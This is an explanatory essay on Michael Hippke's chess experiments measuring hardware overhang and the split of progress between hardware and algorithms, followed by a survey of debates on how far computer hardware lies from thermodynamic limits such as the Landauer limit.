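# Michael Hippke on the limits of computation and AI takeoff

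## Who Hippke is, what he wrote, and three kinds of limit

Michael Hippke is an independent astrophysicist who has also written a few posts on how much work a given amount of computer hardware can do, and what that implies for artificial intelligence. In the best known, which are about chess, Hippke limited a modern chess program to the computing power of a 1990s home computer and measured how well it still played. These posts appeared in 2020 and 2021 on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosts much of the debate about risks from AI. They are relevant to a dispute about "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People disagree about how fast takeoff would go and where it would stop, and both depend partly on how much further computers and their programs can improve.

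### The astrophysicist and the LessWrong account

On his website, Hippke calls himself "a gentleman scientist doing astrophysics research in my free time" and lists an affiliation with Sonneberg Observatory in Germany. Many of the papers he lists there concern planets around other stars. One, a 2019 paper with René Heller, introduced Transit Least Squares, an algorithm that searches a star's brightness record for the small, regular dips a planet causes as it crosses in front of the star. A survey using the algorithm found an Earth-sized planet in the K2-32 system.

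Another group, eleven numbered papers from 2017 and 2018, is about communication between stars, including how much data a lightweight probe could send home, which frequency gives the highest data rate, and the maximum number of bits a single photon can carry. So he had worked on upper bounds for sending information before he wrote about AI. None of the several dozen papers on the list is about AI or the limits of computers. His writing on those subjects is on LessWrong.

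The LessWrong account bears only the name hippke. The evidence that it belongs to the astrophysicist is circumstantial, but it all points to him. The surname is rare. In one comment, the account's owner answers a question about the far future with a full citation of a 1979 paper by the physicist Freeman Dyson and explains why the accelerating expansion of the universe spoils Dyson's idea. A later post, *Exploring GPT4′s world model*, tests the language model GPT-4 on school-level questions and opens with Emilia Galotti, the heroine of a classic German play.

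### The chess posts and what prompted them

There are three chess posts, each with its own question:

- *Measuring hardware overhang* (August 2020, with tests Hippke ran in 2019): how well does a modern chess program play on the much slower computers of the past?
- *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (15 July 2021): what does that comparison look like when the sources are public and other people can repeat the steps?
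- *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (16 July 2021): how much does an old program gain from a modern computer, and how much computing would it need to catch up with a modern program?

Hippke defines hardware overhang as "a situation where sufficient compute is available, but the algorithms are suboptimal". "Compute" means computing power. The machines are already good enough for some task, but the programs don't use them well, so performance can jump when a better program arrives. Getting better results from the same hardware by improving the program is called algorithmic progress.

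Hippke cared about the overhang because of AI. Creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more computing than running it, so a developer who had just built a very capable AI might be able to run it on many comparatively slow machines at once. Chess can't show whether that would happen, but it gives one well-documented case of the gap between hardware and programs. Hippke put that gap at about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing. He contrasted this with *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton, which he read as crediting clever algorithms with a factor of two or less.

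The 2020 post might have remained a single experiment if Paul Christiano had not asked a related question in July 2021. Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), published *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered between $1,000 and $10,000 for an answer. He wanted to know how easy it is to improve software, because AI that does AI research would greatly increase the effort going into improving it. Chess was a useful test case because it has a long record and an unusually clear measure of success.

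Programmers tune a program for the computers of its day, so a contest between an old program and a new one favours whichever was written for the machine being used. Christiano distinguished between better software, bigger computers, and software that is merely better suited to bigger computers. He proposed two matches to separate these effects. The first, on the old hardware, would find how little computing the new program needs to beat the old one. This measures the improvement at the job the old program was built for. The second, on the new hardware, would find how much computing the old program needs to compete with the new one, which also includes the effect of adaptation. The two ratios could differ greatly. In Christiano's invented example, the new program wins with 1% of the old hardware, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware to compete.

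A reader pointed out that Hippke had already done half of this. Christiano replied that the earlier work would probably earn Hippke $1,000. A larger prize would require the other half of the experiment, the raw data, instructions for reproducing the numbers, and careful controls for memory and for endgame tables, which are stored solutions for positions with few pieces left. Hippke answered that he still had the data and the scripts, and the two July posts followed about a week later.

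Some readers of Christiano's request doubted that chess was worth studying. One argued that a long, smooth record of progress itself makes a field unusual. Chess programs, this reader said, improved through many small tricks, whereas in other problems a single paper has cut the computing needed by twenty orders of magnitude. Another thought that the strongest game programs now owe their strength to neural networks, which nobody could have trained on a computer from 1997. Christiano agreed that the improvements differ in kind, but argued that the returns to research in several different fields are still some evidence about the returns in AI. That seems right, and it also means that chess alone is one data point.

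### Elo, nodes and MIPS

Hippke's results come in three units. The Elo rating expresses playing strength as a number, and only differences between ratings mean anything. Count a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. A player whose rating is *d* points above the opponent's should then score, on average per game,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Equal players get 0.5. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), a study that uses a chess program (or "engine") to grade human moves, gives a rating of about 3,300 points to Stockfish 8, the open-source engine in Hippke's first two posts. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, was rated 2,872 in January 2020. For that difference of 428 points, the formula gives 0.92, so Stockfish should score about 92 points over a hundred games against him.

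That figure is approximate, because Stockfish's rating comes from games against other engines and Carlsen's from games against people, and ratings from separate pools of players are not exactly comparable. Even among engines, ratings depend on the choice of opponents. When the Stockfish team plays its own versions against each other, version 13 is 631 points ahead of version 3, but the gap is 379 on a public list that compares many different engines, as Hippke noted in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*.

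A node is one chess position that a program examines. An engine picks its move by looking ahead through its possible moves, the replies to them, and so on, and the number of positions multiplies at every step. Nodes per move therefore measure how much computing went into a move on any machine. This let Hippke simulate old computers without owning any, by giving a faster machine less time to think. In *A closer look at chess scalings* he started from a processor that runs Stockfish 8 at 777,000 nodes per second. With 22.5 seconds for each move, it examines about 17.5 million nodes per move. A machine ten times as fast reaches the same number in a little over two seconds.

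MIPS, millions of instructions per second, is a rough measure of a processor's speed. In the 2020 post, Hippke converted thinking time into MIPS, and MIPS into the year when a processor of that speed was on sale. For example, a 100 MHz 486 chip, which he dates to 1994, runs at 70 MIPS. He thought his computing estimates were off by perhaps 20% and certainly by less than 50%, which hardly matters for a result in powers of ten.

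A year later, however, he preferred to count nodes directly, because an instruction count leaves out factors such as memory speed, which a benchmark of Stockfish on a real computer includes. The benchmarks he collected range from 1,000 nodes per second on a 386 from 1989 to 71.5 million on a desktop processor from 2021, a factor of about 71,000. Changing the unit also reduced his estimate of the gap at Kasparov's level from 15 years to closer to ten.

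### Physics, machines and diminishing returns

"The limits of computation" can mean at least three things, and an argument about one of them may say little about the others.

Physics sets limits that engineering cannot overcome. The one that matters most here is the Landauer limit, the minimum energy a computer must release as heat to erase one bit of information. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* uses it as a reference point for how much more efficient chips could become. The three chess posts contain no calculation of this kind.

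Hippke did take up the subject in a short post, *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, which he published after the chess series. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the whole range of things people can.) He assumes that the Landauer limit holds and that reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, is impractical. He concludes from this and a further assumption about diminishing returns that exponential improvement would probably break down before a "singularity", a runaway in which AI keeps improving itself. He does not derive the limit in the post, but treats it as a premise and assigns it a probability.

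In a comment, hippke also puts present computers three orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit and refers to "my article here on Lesswrong" without giving its title. He may have meant *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, where a reader's comment discusses a gap of the same size, but there is little evidence for this beyond that figure and the subject.

Present machines also have practical limits, which shift as people build better ones. A program may need more memory than a computer has. Hippke points out in *Measuring hardware overhang* that older 32-bit processors can use at most 4 gigabytes, so a large neural network will not run on them at all. A program may also need a type of chip that the computer lacks. Neural networks run best on graphics processors and similar chips, which do many simple calculations in parallel, and the neural chess engine he tried was less suited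 to old hardware than Stockfish. A machine may also be too slow to produce an answer in time. Hippke's example is a self-driving car controlled by an Atari, which no algorithm could make work. These limits shrink a hardware overhang because they reduce the number of old computers that a new program could use.

Then there are diminishing returns, where the machine works perfectly well and more computing buys less and less. Suppose that rating depends on computing *C* as

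rating = *a* + *b* · log₁₀(*C*).

Every tenfold increase in computing then adds the same *b* points, but going from 1 unit to 10 takes 9 extra units, and going from 10 to 100 takes 90. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), which cites two of Hippke's posts, fitted this formula to 31 data points from the history of computer chess and found *b* to be 242. That is about 73 points per doubling, close to the 70 that chess programmers quote as a rule of thumb. The pattern also appears in American weather forecasts, where a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a temperature error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller.

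On a logarithmic curve, each equal gain takes more computing than the last, but there is no ceiling. Hippke reported a stronger slowdown for a single chess engine, in which the gain from each doubling shrinks as computing grows. That would mean the curve really does flatten. The two findings are compatible because a fixed program can stop benefiting from more computing while its successors still benefit. The 2022 study followed chess systems over decades in which programmers kept rewriting them to exploit faster machines, whereas Hippke held the program fixed and varied only the computing.

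He also uses "diminishing returns" for the reverse case, in which the computer stays the same and the programs improve. In 2020 he said he suspected that the total gain from better algorithms on a machine like a 486 would stay below three orders of magnitude. His experiments tested only programs that existed at the time.

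## What the chess experiments measured

### A new program on old hardware

In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. With his first experiment, Hippke wanted to find out how small a computer could have done the same with a better program.

Hippke ran about 10,000 games with cutechess-cli, a tool that plays engines against each other and computes the rating difference from the score. Stockfish 8 played copies of itself that could search fewer nodes, and it played older engines whose ratings tied the results to a known scale. He then used old benchmarks to link each speed to a year.

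In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* he repeated the work as a ladder. Stockfish 8 with 90 seconds for 40 moves played Stockfish 8 with 45 seconds, and he kept halving from there. He took the rating of the top rung, 3,302, from a public list and subtracted the loss at each step. The two runs agree well:

| Computing | Elo, 2020 run | Elo, 2021 run |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 139,814 | 3407 | – |
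| 17,476 | 3318 | 3302 |
| 2,184 | 3225 | 3240 |
| 273 | 3051 | 3030 |
| 68 | 2831 | 2802 |
| 17 | 2470 | 2439 |
| 4.3 | 1910 | 1903 |

The first column is in MIPS for 2020 and in thousands of nodes per move for 2021. The two lists hold practically the same numbers even though the units are unrelated, so the 2020 list is probably a series of repeatedly halved values labeled as MIPS, not a set of measured processor speeds. Hippke's comment to a reader that the MIPS values were only a "lookup table" from the year supports this interpretation.

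Kasparov's rating at the time was about 2,850. In the 2020 run, Stockfish 8 played at roughly that level at 68 MIPS, about the speed of the 486 from 1994. So with a modern program, a desktop computer could have matched the champion three years before the supercomputer did. Hippke bases his estimate of a ten-year overhang, or two to three orders of magnitude, on this result.

That is the gap at its widest. Hippke agreed with a reader who suggested that Stockfish matches the engines of about 2000 with only 1.5 orders of magnitude less computing. The gap also narrows on machines as slow as a 386, where no program can do much. It also depends on the kind of program. Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a neural network, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo.

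Two statements in the 2020 post don't fit its own data. Hippke wrote that Stockfish falls below 3,000 Elo at "a few times 10^3" MIPS, but in his table it plays at 3,225 or better at that speed and drops below 3,000 only near 200 MIPS. He also wrote that the fall takes a decrease of two to three orders of magnitude from 10^5 MIPS, which fits 200, so the exponent is probably a slip. The second statement is that Elo scales approximately with the square of compute. If it did, doubling the compute would quadruple the rating, but in the data the last doubling adds 32 points to a rating of 3,375. Elo rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, and the curve flattens towards the top.

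The date is less certain than the rating. In 2021 Hippke moved the year in which Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level to 1997, compared with about 2006 for the PC engines people had at the time. His own benchmarks would allow an earlier year. Interpolating in the 2021 ladder shows that Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 nodes per move to play at 2,850, or about 3,700 nodes per second at 22.5 seconds a move. That speed falls between the 1,000 nodes per second of a 386 from 1989 and the 6,200 of a Pentium from 1995. Hippke warned that his match of speeds to years could be off by "a factor of a few" for that period, which is enough to account for the difference.

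Marco Meloni's *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* (2021) provides a useful check on Hippke's result because it uses a different reference engine. Meloni played more than 110,000 games, with Fruit 2.2.1 as the anchor, rated 2,830 on a list calibrated partly against human players. Stockfish 13 needed fewer than 100,000 nodes per move to beat Fruit. Because Stockfish 13 is much stronger than Stockfish 8, this supports the order of magnitude of Hippke's result but not the exact figure.

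### An old program on new hardware

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports the reverse experiment, in which Hippke compared two versions of the same engine, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Between those years, the speed of a good processor costing under $1,000 rose about eightfold, from 10 to 78 million nodes per second. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation (uncertainty range 30 to 35) to match Stockfish 13, so the hardware gains alone would not have closed the gap between them.

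Giving Stockfish 3 the eightfold increase closed 189 points of the gap. That is half of the 379-point gap on the public list, or 30% of the 631-point gap in the Stockfish team's own matches. Hippke therefore credited hardware with 30 to 50% of the progress and algorithms with the rest. The lower figure seems better, because the 189 points also come from games between Stockfish versions and are probably inflated in the same way as the 631. If progress is measured in doublings of computing instead of Elo, hardware supplied three and the program was worth five, so hardware's share is three eighths.

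Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less and assumed that longer games would give the same result. Later measurements make that doubtful, because the extra computing a weaker program needs to match a better one can evidently grow with the time available. According to *Useful data*, the Stockfish project's page of its own test results, Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times the thinking time to match Stockfish 17 in ten-second games, but about 16 times in one-minute games.

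Eight years is a short span, and Christiano had asked for an engine from 2000 or earlier, so Hippke chose Rebel 6. It was a strong commercial program of the 1990s that its author had converted to the modern interface. Stockfish won all 1,000 games of an overnight match against it. A player who loses every game has no measurable rating, so the result showed only that the gap was large.

Hippke then rented an 18-core server from Amazon to play more games. Each engine had 128 MB of memory and no opening book or endgame tables, and neither could calculate during the opponent's turn. In 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, Rebel drew 18, all with the white pieces, and won none. Those draws gave Rebel nine points out of 1,911, which corresponds to a gap of about 930 Elo by the standard formula. Hippke reported 941, plus or minus 63.

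From there he split the progress of some 25 years into two parts:

- Stockfish 13 has a rating of 3,630 on modern hardware, so Rebel on the same hardware comes out at 3,630 − 941 = 2,689.
- Rebel's rating on a Pentium 90 in 1996 was 2,415. Better hardware therefore gave it 2,689 − 2,415 = 274 points.
- The whole distance from the old program on the old machine to the new program on the new one is 3,630 − 2,415 = 1,215 points.
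- Hardware accounts for 274 / 1,215, or 23%, and algorithms for the remaining 77%.

Before running the experiments, Hippke predicted in a comment under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* that algorithms would account for about 70% of the progress, give or take ten points. He first wrote the split the wrong way round and corrected it when Christiano asked. The result was close to his prediction.

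The 23% hardware share is still the least certain number in the three posts. The stated error of 63 points alone allows anything from 17 to 28%. The subtraction also mixes ratings from two lists, with 2,415 from a Swedish list of 1996 and 3,630 from a recent one. If the two scales were 100 points apart, the share would move to 16 or 28%, depending on the direction.

Hippke's settings also don't match the 17.5 million nodes per move he states. He gave each side 60 seconds for 40 moves plus 0.6 seconds per move, on processor cores that search 1.5 million nodes per second, which works out at about 3.2 million nodes per move. If the lower figure is right, Rebel had about 35 times the computing it had on the Pentium, not the 200 times he assumed, and 3,630 is too high a rating for Stockfish in such fast games.

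Hippke himself wondered whether 274 points, or 36 per doubling, was too small a gain from 200 times the computing. In *time odds matches* (2021), a set of 35,750 games published on a website devoted to Rebel, three engines rated between 2,600 and 2,800 gained 61 to 127 points from each doubling. Self-play somewhat inflates those gains, but the difference is large enough to suggest that 23% understates how much hardware helped Rebel.

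### Why the split depends on the years compared

Hippke attributed about 50% of the gap to hardware over eight years and 23% over 25, and he considered the two results consistent. For a fixed program, each doubling of computing adds less than the one before. The few doublings in a short span still help an old program considerably, but the later doublings in a long span add little, so better programs account for a growing share of the gap. Hippke concluded that no fixed percentage would be a good answer and gave the hardware share as a function of time, about 50% over ten years and 22% over 25.

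A reader of the results put this into a simple formula, Elo = ln(ln *C*) + *t*, where *C* is computing and *t* is time, leaving out all constants. If computing grows exponentially, so that *C* = e^*t*, then Elo equals ln *t* + *t* and rises at a rate of 1/*t* + 1. Hardware contributes the 1/*t* and software the 1, so hardware contributes more early on and software more later. The reader called the formula a guess at the shape of a graph, but it shows how steady progress in both inputs can produce a changing split.

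Hardware's share of the improvement depends as much on the unit of measurement as on the years chosen. Hippke found that Rebel 6 searching 16 million nodes per move plays about level with Stockfish 13 searching 20,000. On his laptop, those searches took 21 seconds and 0.026 seconds per move, a factor of 800. The better program was therefore worth nearly ten doublings of computing, and the hardware, using his factor of 200, was worth between seven and eight. Measured in doublings, hardware contributed 44% of the improvement, compared with 23% when measured in Elo for the same two engines.

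The factor is only 800 because Stockfish loses more points with later halvings of its thinking time. The first few halvings lower its rating only slightly, but later ones lower it by 100 points each, then 200 or more, so fewer than ten erase its whole lead of 941 points. Rebel would need a much larger factor to catch up with Stockfish. At 36 points per doubling, it would need 26 more doublings, a factor of over 60 million, and more if its gains kept shrinking. Nobody has played that match, and every doubt about the 274 points also applies to this extrapolation. But Christiano's pair of matches was meant to show this difference between slowing Stockfish down and speeding Rebel up.

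Christiano later compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the winner of the 1995 computer chess championship, using graphs that Hippke had made. He chose Stockfish 8 because later versions use a small neural network, and he wanted to exclude the computing used to train it. He inferred that modern algorithms would have let a team win that championship with about 50 times less computing than Fritz used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. By this measure, software mattered several times less than hardware.

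He added that the ranking reverses for 2015-level performance, because "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance". He also thought the saving would be much larger against Deep Blue, which relied on brute speed. It searched 200 million positions per second, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*.

That study attributes 88% of the variation in chess performance to computing power, compared with Hippke's 23%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict. The study compares successive programs rather than one program on two machines, so its 88% also includes any software gains that coincided with gains in computing power.

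### Whether the curve really flattens

All of this depends on diminishing returns, and the writer Gwern doubted that they were as strong as they looked. In the comments on *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Gwern brought up Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle and reported in the early 1980s that its rating gains shrank as the search got deeper. Thompson had little computing power and tried only a few depths. Gwern called such reports "suspicious" and suspected that practitioners mistake an ordinary logarithm or power law for a curve that is levelling out.

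The two are easy to confuse because a logarithmic curve also has diminishing returns. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a rating that rises with the logarithm of computing is equivalent to a power law in playing strength. Strength here is defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. It is proportional to 10^(rating/400), so it grows as *C*^(*b*/400), where *C* is the amount of computing and *b* is the number of rating points gained from ten times the computing. With the historical value of 242 for *b*, each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the odds by about four.

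If playing strength grew logarithmically with computation, each doubling would add the same number of points. In the best data the gain falls, so the curve is really flattening. Laskos, in *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, measured 13 successive doublings for the engine Houdini 3, with 5,000 games for each of the early steps and about 1,000 for each of the late ones. The gain fell from 303 points at the first doubling to 156 at the sixth and 68 at the thirteenth, without ever rising. Hippke added most of these figures to his own graph. Meloni's curve for Stockfish 13 also nearly levels out, although only a few hundred games were played at the highest setting.

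So Gwern's suspicion does not hold for fixed engines in general. It is more plausible for the last four doublings in Hippke's own data, which gained Stockfish 8 only 35, 28, 20 and 14 points. In roughly the same range of nodes per move, an older version of the engine gained 218 points, or about 73 per doubling, when the Stockfish project gave it eight times the thinking time. In *time odds matches*, Stockfish 11 still gained 54 points from the last of its four doublings.

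There are two likely reasons Hippke's figures are so low. He played only 100 games per step in this part of the ladder, and the command he published doesn't load a set of opening positions, so every game began from the normal starting position. Strong engines mostly draw from that position, which shrinks the measured rating difference. The Stockfish project's FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that produces only a small Elo difference.

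The lower half of the ladder has a different fault. Hippke raised the number of games to 1,000 there, so chance should shift each result by only a dozen points or so, yet successive halvings produced losses of 67, 53, 175, 86, 277, 201 and 335 points. If he kept halving the clock as in his published command, the last games lasted a few hundredths of a second, and the computer may not have kept time accurately. In the 2020 run, by contrast, the losses grow smoothly from about 30 points per halving at the top to 309 at the bottom.

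Whether a flattening curve ever reaches a ceiling is a further question, and the data cannot settle it. Laskos fitted the gain from the *n*th doubling as

gain = 323 / (0.060 · *n*^1.59 + 1).

Because the exponent is greater than 1, the gains add up to a finite total even over infinitely many doublings. Laskos estimated a rating of 4,870 for perfect play, and 4,810 after including one more measured doubling. Hippke instead fitted a logarithm of a logarithm, for which the gain per doubling shrinks roughly as 1/*n*. The sum of 1/*n* grows without limit, but extremely slowly. Chess is a finite game, so there must be a best possible player, but thirteen doublings are too few to tell these two curves apart.

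### Memory and endgame tables

Christiano was concerned that Hippke's 2020 experiment had slowed the processor without shrinking the memory. Stockfish 8 had 1 GB of memory throughout, far more than a 486 owner would have had. Hippke admitted that this was "probably already stretching it" and guessed that correcting it would shorten the overhang by less than a year.

Engines use memory mainly for a hash table, a store of positions they have already analysed. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke put the effect of its size at only a few Elo, which is too low for very small tables. In *Useful data*, cutting the table of Stockfish 15.1 from 64 MB to 1 MB lowers its rating by 48 points in one-minute games, and cutting it from 256 MB to 1 MB lowers it by 95 points in four-minute games. But near Kasparov's level, halving the computing lowers the rating by about 100 points,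 so even the larger loss is equivalent to no more than a factor of two in computing. A slowed engine also visits fewer positions and takes longer to fill its table, which should make the real loss smaller.

Another reader pointed out that memory has become slower relative to processors. A 486 waited about 15 clock cycles for data from memory, while a recent chip can wait 100. The reader therefore expected old machines to play chess better than their MIPS suggest. Hippke checked this against Stockfish benchmarks and found a difference of about a factor of two, which reduced the overhang slightly. He swapped the two processors' results, but his conclusion still holds. His figures give 20 nodes per second per MIPS for a Pentium 150 and 47 for a modern AMD chip, so the old machine does worse than its MIPS suggest.

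Endgame tables matter even less. Hippke estimated that the largest ones, which cover positions with up to seven pieces and occupy 140 TB, add about 50 Elo. The Stockfish project measured a gain of 16 Elo for Stockfish 8 with six-piece tables.

Hippke ran Stockfish 8, a program written for modern processors, without adapting it to older machines. He thought that adapting it might make it a few times faster on an old machine, which would make the overhang larger than the one he measured.

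## How far hardware is from the limits set by physics

In *Interstellar Communication. VIII. Hard limits on the number of bits per photon* (2018), Hippke used the uncertainty principle to show that a single photon can carry at most about 59 bits in practice. For computing, he only mentioned a gap of three orders of magnitude between hardware and the Landauer limit, without showing how he calculated it. The estimates below are other people's, and some differ from his by a factor of thousands.

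### The least energy for one bit

Suppose a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 and nobody knows which. Erasing it means setting it to 0 in either case. The cell had two possible states and now has one, so its entropy has fallen by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, and they gain it as heat. At temperature *T* that heat is at least

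*E* = *kT* ln 2.

At 300 K, about room temperature, this comes to 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

The physicist Rolf Landauer predicted in 1961 that erasing data must release a minimum amount of heat. Experimenters took half a century to measure that heat, as Johnston reported in *Wiping data will cost you energy* (2012). They trapped a tiny bead with a laser that gave it two places to rest, and tracked the bead as it moved between them. The limit applies only to erasure. Landauer pointed out in *Information is physical* (1991) that a computing step itself has no minimum energy requirement.

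The minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls with temperature, and at 10 K it is a thirtieth of its value at room temperature. *Slysh haloes* (2026), a paper about detecting alien technology, argues that advanced civilisations would compute at low temperatures for this reason. Hippke mentioned a related idea in *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019), in which digital minds hibernate until the universe is colder, and noted that other physicists had challenged it. On Earth, cooling a computer to 10 K doesn't reduce the total energy needed, because even a perfect refrigerator uses 29 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 10 K to 300 K, which cancels the saving.

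### From erasures to operations

The research group Forethought turned this into a limit for AI chips in March 2025. An arithmetic operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two of them and gives out one, so eight bits disappear. Forethought allowed a little extra for intermediate steps and rounded to 10 erasures per operation. With about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, that makes 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Chips at the time managed about 10^13, so the headroom was

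3 × 10^19 / 10^13 = 3 × 10^6,

or roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Each doubling of efficiency narrows the gap to the physical limit by only 0.3 orders of magnitude, so a newer chip ten times as efficient would still be 5.5 orders of magnitude short. The limit also depends on precision. If a maker quotes a chip's speed for 4-bit numbers, each operation erases about half as many bits, so the limit to compare it with is about twice as high.

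The number of erasures assumed per operation matters far more. A reader of *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs* made a similar calculation for the PlayStation 5, which performs 10^13 operations per second on 200 watts. At the Landauer limit, 200 watts would allow nearly 10^23 erasures per second, a gap of ten orders of magnitude. The reader assumed that each operation takes a million erasures, which accounts for six of the ten, attributed one more to inefficiency, and was left with three. With Forethought's 10 erasures per operation, the same console would be almost nine orders of magnitude from the limit. Estimates of three and 6.5 orders of magnitude can therefore both be calculated correctly.

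The million is an estimate of how many transistors switch in present circuits, whereas 10 is close to the logical minimum. A conventional circuit should fall between them. To multiply two 8-bit numbers by long multiplication in binary, a circuit needs 64 gates to form the rows and about 250 more to add them up. Almost every gate takes in more bits than it gives out, so the circuit erases a few hundred bits. Avoiding these erasures would require a multiplier that recovers its intermediate results, which is already a small piece of reversible computing. Replacing 10 with a few hundred is enough to lower Forethought's figure by about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

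### Cannell's case for a nearer limit

The most detailed argument that hardware has little usable room for improvement came out of a dispute about the human brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to wipe out humanity, had written that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience, argued against this in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). His earlier post *Brain Efficiency* contains the calculations and puts the brain within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for its size.

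Cannell gives a similar estimate for graphics chips. A 2021 chip used around 100 watts, while a hypothetical one whose transistors each switched a single electron would need about 1 watt for the same work. After accounting for unavoidable wiring, Cannell thinks there is room for a ten- to hundredfold improvement. He limits this claim to conventional machines, which erase bits as they compute.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil (2023) replied that most of Cannell's premises are about engineering and that thermodynamics implies none of them.

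**Reliable switching.** Heat jostles electrons, so a switch that uses only *kT* ln 2 per bit (the Landauer limit, about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature) is too unreliable to be useful. Cannell's figures give an error rate of 49% at that energy and 1% at 0.1 electronvolts. A chip with billions of transistors needs roughly 1 electronvolt per bit, more than 50 times the Landauer limit. DaemonicSigil accepts that a reliable bit needs this energy while it exists, but argues that a suitable device could recover most of it when the bit is erased, rather than losing it all as heat.

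Cannell answered that no conventional computer does so. DaemonicSigil followed up with calculations in *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, and Cannell objected that using little energy on average over many attempts is different from erasing one particular bit reliably. DaemonicSigil has the better case on the physics, since a slow enough erasure can approach the minimum energy. But a processor that switches billions of times a second can't erase bits that slowly, and present chips throw the signal energy away.

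This table shows the effect on Forethought's estimate. Every row starts from 10^13 operations per joule, and the third row assumes 300 erasures for the ordinary multiplier described above.

| Assumption | Least energy per operation (joules) | Headroom (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 erasures at the Landauer limit | 2.9 × 10^−20 | 6.5 |
| 10 erasures at 1 electronvolt | 1.6 × 10^−18 | 4.8 |
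| 300 erasures at 1 electronvolt | 4.8 × 10^−17 | 3.3 |
| Current kind of chip, improved 200-fold | 5 × 10^−16 | 2.3 |

The last row is an estimate by the research group Epoch, which Forethought also cites. Most of the difference between 6.5 and 2.3 comes from requiring the chip to use ordinary gates and voltages.

**Analog arithmetic.** Cannell treats a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, as a device that multiplies with continuous signals. To reach 8-bit precision despite noise, it needs about 100,000 charge carriers, which DaemonicSigil puts at about 6,000 electronvolts per multiplication. DaemonicSigil replied that a computer need not multiply this way, and that the minimum for a digital multiplication is below 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell thought this ignored how engineers actually build multipliers, and the few hundred gates mentioned above partly support his objection. The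 assumption of analog multiplication matters for judging the brain, but AI chips are overwhelmingly digital.

**Wires.** Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which must use energy to pass a bit along. On this model, moving a bit one millimetre takes 10 to 100 femtojoules (10^−15 joules), which is about what real chips use. If this were a law of nature, it would be a severe limit. At 10^13 operations per joule, each operation uses 100 femtojoules, while moving one 8-bit number a millimetre would use 80 to 800. A chip can reach that efficiency only by reusing each number many times once it has arrived.

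DaemonicSigil replies that moving a bit doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. Hippke had met the same question in his work on interstellar messages. *Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (Hippke, Leyland and Learned, 2017) called it "still debated" whether a transmitted bit has a minimum energy. Cannell accepts that light and superconductors can carry signals almost without loss, but considers optical parts too bulky for a chip and superconductors impractical.

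Steven Byrnes, a physicist, explained the match with real chips differently in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*. A normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so using the transistor's voltage for both makes the wire lose about 500,000 times more energy than necessary. Byrnes lists several ways around this, including microscopic voltage converters and tiny mechanical switches. He considers them sound in principle but isn't "holding [his] breath" for any of them to be manufactured.

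A prize contest that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel set up to check Cannell's claims produced a counterexample. One contestant used the data sheet for a thick coaxial cable. When 1 watt at 5 gigahertz enters a 100-metre length, 0.906 watts turn into heat, and the cable can carry up to 160 billion bits per second. It therefore uses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well over a hundred times below Cannell's lower figure. Such a cable can't fit on a chip, but it is enough to refute a universal minimum for wires. In the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Gietelink Oldenziel, who had earlier given a talk on Cannell's view, called the tile model "likely invalid". He also described himself as a layman, so the cable is better evidence than his opinion.

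**Heat.** Cannell calculated that a brain shrunk to a tenth of its radius, using the same power, would reach about 1,180 K. A commenter objected that his formula was for an object that loses heat only by radiation, whereas blood cools a brain and a heat sink cools a chip. The commenter argued that if every dimension is halved, the wires are half as long and give off half the heat. The surface shrinks to a quarter, so each unit of area has to pass twice as much heat, but the heat has half as far to travel, so the temperature stays the same. Cannell replied that a given amount of coolant can carry away only so much heat, and that less coolant fits through a smaller surface.

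The commenter was unsure that the scaling would hold in practice, and neither side tested it. Either way, cooling limits how densely a machine can be packed and how fast it can run, which is separate from how many operations it performs per joule. A data centre can spread its chips out, but this makes the connections between them longer.

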